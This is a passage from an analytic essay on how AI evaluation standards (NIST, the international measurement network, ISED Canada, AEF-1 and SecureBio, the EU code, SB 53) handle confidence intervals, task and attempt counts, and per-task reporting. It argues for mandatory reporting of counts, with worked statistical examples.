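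NIST's draft AI 800-2 recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and claims that don't go beyond what the benchmark covers, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026). *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from a group of researchers at Princeton University, quotes more of the statistical detail. The draft separates variation in the model's output from variation due to the choice of test items, and treats the number of trials per item as a balance between cost and uncertainty. It also advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results".

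An evaluator who followed that last piece of advice, with the number of trials for each item, would give readers nearly everything they need, but evaluators are only advised to consider it. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further by making repeated runs a basic requirement and having evaluators report how much each task's outcome varies between runs. They are concerned about reliability, because an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix or work around than one that fails different tasks each time, even if both have the same average score.

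The figures they ask for would also let a reader calculate the effective sample size without knowing which tasks the model solved. For pass-or-fail tasks, the intraclass correlation (ρ) is 1 minus the average variance within tasks divided by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of 200 attempts, ten at each of twenty tasks, and the variance within a task averages 0.105. Then $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$, so ρ is 0.5 and the effective sample size is about 36.

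NIST's other document, AI 800-3, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions. NIST wants evaluators to state which they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions. It doesn't prescribe a formula and says no single one suits every evaluation.

The method it demonstrates is a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the chance $p_{ij}$ that model i answers question j correctly follows

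$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_i-d_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the model's ability and $d_j$ is the question's difficulty. The difficulties follow a bell curve, and its width determines how much a score would change with a different set of questions. When the assumptions hold, this gives narrower intervals for accuracy on similar questions than a simple average does. But an analyst needs the outcome of every question to fit it, so an outsider can't apply it to a published average.

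The method can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the table questions produced more variation from one question to the next but more consistent results on the same question. Repeated attempts at the table questions would therefore add less information.

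The estimated difficulties on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. This is a reason for caution about scores broken down by human ratings, such as the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice and expert levels. Tasks with the same label may differ a lot in difficulty for a model, which makes an average over eight of them less certain.

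### The international network

NIST and the UK institute belong to a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), members met in December 2025 and published a preliminary list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a fuller document, *Best Practice*. The Network advises outside evaluators to run several trials per item, document how many they ran, and choose the number of items by power analysis where possible. It also asks them to explain how they combine trials into a score, such as by pass@k or an average, and to report a standard error, confidence interval or Bayesian interval, though they can choose what the interval covers.

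The network considers summary statistics insufficient on their own and wants evaluators to keep full logs, which would contain the outcome of every attempt. The document contains no instruction to publish per-task outcomes, however.

The document also excludes many of the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities. It covers automatically graded question-and-answer tests and leaves other guidance to cover agents, red-teaming, expert assessments and studies of how much a model helps people. The network expects many of the practices to apply to agents too, but the document doesn't address the questions raised by exploit suites or simulated computer networks. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results.

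The network advises evaluators to tune prompts on 70% to 80% of a suite's items and keep the other 20% to 30% for the final score, so that prompts aren't tuned to the test. Scoring fewer items makes the result less certain, which is mainly a problem for small suites. On ExploitBench, the final score would rest on eight to 12 of the 41 bugs. On the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, keeping a quarter would double the margin on a score of 58%, from 5.4 points to 10.8. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. With a small suite, it may be better to tune on a different set of tasks.

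ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series of posts by members of the network, proposes that almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals, and that these should cover performance on similar questions, not just the ones in the test. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. This matches the Wilson interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

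The post is slightly wrong to describe the interval as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions, because a second test would have its own sampling error. The second score would fall inside the first test's interval only about 83% of the time, and a range meant to contain it 95% of the time would run from roughly 73% to 93%. The post is right, though, that scores of 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions don't establish which model is better. Even if the second model correctly answered every question the first did, plus four more, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.125.

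ISED Canada doesn't ask specifically for attempts or per-task outcomes. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it would vary the level of detail by audience, with the least for the public, more for governments and other trusted bodies, and the full findings for the developer.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's principles

Outside evaluators have also set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio helped write it and applies it along with its own additional practices. SecureBio groups its AEF-1 commitments into five areas: access to the model, conflicts of interest, independence in analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

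These commitments mostly concern whether readers can trust the evaluator. SecureBio doesn't accept funding that depends on its results, and it doesn't let developers redact findings for being unfavourable. If it removes something hazardous or confidential, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. Such terms matter because developers can have a say in what evaluators publish. For example, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval.

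The commitments on statistics are much looser. SecureBio promises to disclose which evaluations it ran, the settings, the results and the period of access, in enough detail for readers to interpret them. That list doesn't include the number of tasks, the number of attempts or any measure of uncertainty.

SecureBio also has a policy against publishing per-task outcomes. It reports "overall summary statistics, so developers cannot pinpoint and optimize on specific tasks". The concern is reasonable because SecureBio runs the same private tests on successive models, and a developer that knew which tasks its model had failed could train for them. Identifying tasks only by number might not prevent this if the developer could match the numbers to tasks it had seen.

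Under the policy, SecureBio could still give readers enough to calculate an effective sample size. It could publish ρ, which is itself a summary statistic, or a count of how many tasks the model solved ten times, nine times and so on. For example, if the model solved six tasks in all ten attempts and fourteen in none, a table of those counts would show the full spread without identifying any task. Readers couldn't use the table to compare two models task by task, but they could calculate a standard error for each model.

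SecureBio also keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it has shared. With few private tasks, this check can detect only large differences. For example, with 100 shared tasks, 50 private ones, one attempt at each and scores near 60%, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points. The check would probably miss a 10-point gain that a developer's model got from having seen the shared tasks.

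### Telling a regulator and telling the public

The table compares what the texts ask for. Its first row concerns the report that the AI Office receives.

| Text | Status | Audience | Tasks and attempts | Per-task outcomes | What the error bar covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | AI Office; summary for the public | Tasks described, no counts specified | Samples, more on request | Not specified |
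| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Binding | Public | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| NIST's two documents | Voluntary | Evaluator decides | Attempts are a setting to choose | To consider | Evaluator should state it |
| International network | Voluntary | Evaluator decides | Choose and document | Keep in logs | Evaluator decides |
| Canadian post | Voluntary | Varies by level of detail | Describe the dataset | Not specified | Similar questions |
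| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Adopted by members | Public | Not specified | Withheld | Not specified |

A regulator, unlike the public, can look at hazardous questions, ask for missing counts and check whether a public summary matches the full results. It also receives reports from several companies, so it could learn typical values of ρ for different kinds of test and use them when a developer's own test is too small to estimate ρ.

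However, the public benefits only if the regulator has the staff to do this and can share what it finds. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter asked for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, in a statement included with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to whatever developers submit, so the office can't simply publish the counts.

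Suppose a developer privately reports to the AI Office that a model succeeded in 60 of 200 attempts across twenty tasks, and includes the outcomes for each task. The AI Office could then calculate whether the standard error was 3 percentage points or 10. The developer's public summary might state only that the model showed limited ability to write exploits, so an outside reader couldn't calculate the success rate or its standard error. Under SB 53, the reader might get the 30% success rate but not the number of attempts or tasks.

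The Canadian proposal would help that reader more than its wording suggests. If a report gives a score of 30% with a 95% interval of 15% to 45%, and states that the interval covers similar tasks, the standard error is about 7.7 points. The reader can then get an effective sample size of about 36, without any counts, by dividing 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) by the square of 0.077. The reader would have to trust the developer's calculation, and the method fails for scores near zero. Without the statement, though, the reader could not tell what the interval covers.

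### Whether to fix the rules now

The main argument against fixed statistical rules is that the methods are still changing. If a regulator had required Miller's error bars in 2024, Bowyer and colleagues' results for small suites would have made the rule look out of date within months. A rule written for success rates also wouldn't fit a different kind of measure, such as METR's time horizon.

ISED Canada warns that fixed rules can also be gamed. A developer that had to use at least 100 tasks could write five variations on each of 20 exploits. If the model always solved all five variations or none, the effective sample size would be 20. A minimum number of tasks could also discourage evaluators from building tests like the UK institute's Zero Energy network, which took five months and counts as a single task.

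The EU code allows change for similar reasons. In its recitals, the developers who sign it recognise that the best methods are still evolving, that a report's detail should be proportionate to the risk, and that a developer may find a better way to reach the same standard of safety.

These are good arguments against prescribing a formula or a minimum sample size, but they are much weaker against requiring reports to include counts. The number of tasks, the number of attempts and the outcomes record what the evaluators did, and they stay useful when the methods change. Kaur could still use the counts in Anthropic's Claude 2 card three years after its release, but the card left out one count, which better statistical methods cannot recover.

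A regulator could therefore make the counts mandatory and leave the choice of interval to guidance. The chairs of the code's safety chapter proposed a review about every two years, with continuing advice from the AI Office in between. That advice could draw on RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which collected practices for all three of the code's standards of rigour two months before the Commission published the code. Reporting the counts should take developers little extra work, since anyone who keeps the logs that the international network recommends already has the numbers.

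A rule requiring developers to report counts would still need exceptions. A long conversation in expert red-teaming may not divide naturally into attempts, and reporting a count could make the result look more precise than it is. In that case, the developer could state that no count exists and explain why. For a hazardous test with very few tasks, the developer could send the full outcomes to the regulator and publish the effective sample size. Both exceptions would leave gaps in the public record, but readers would know where they were.
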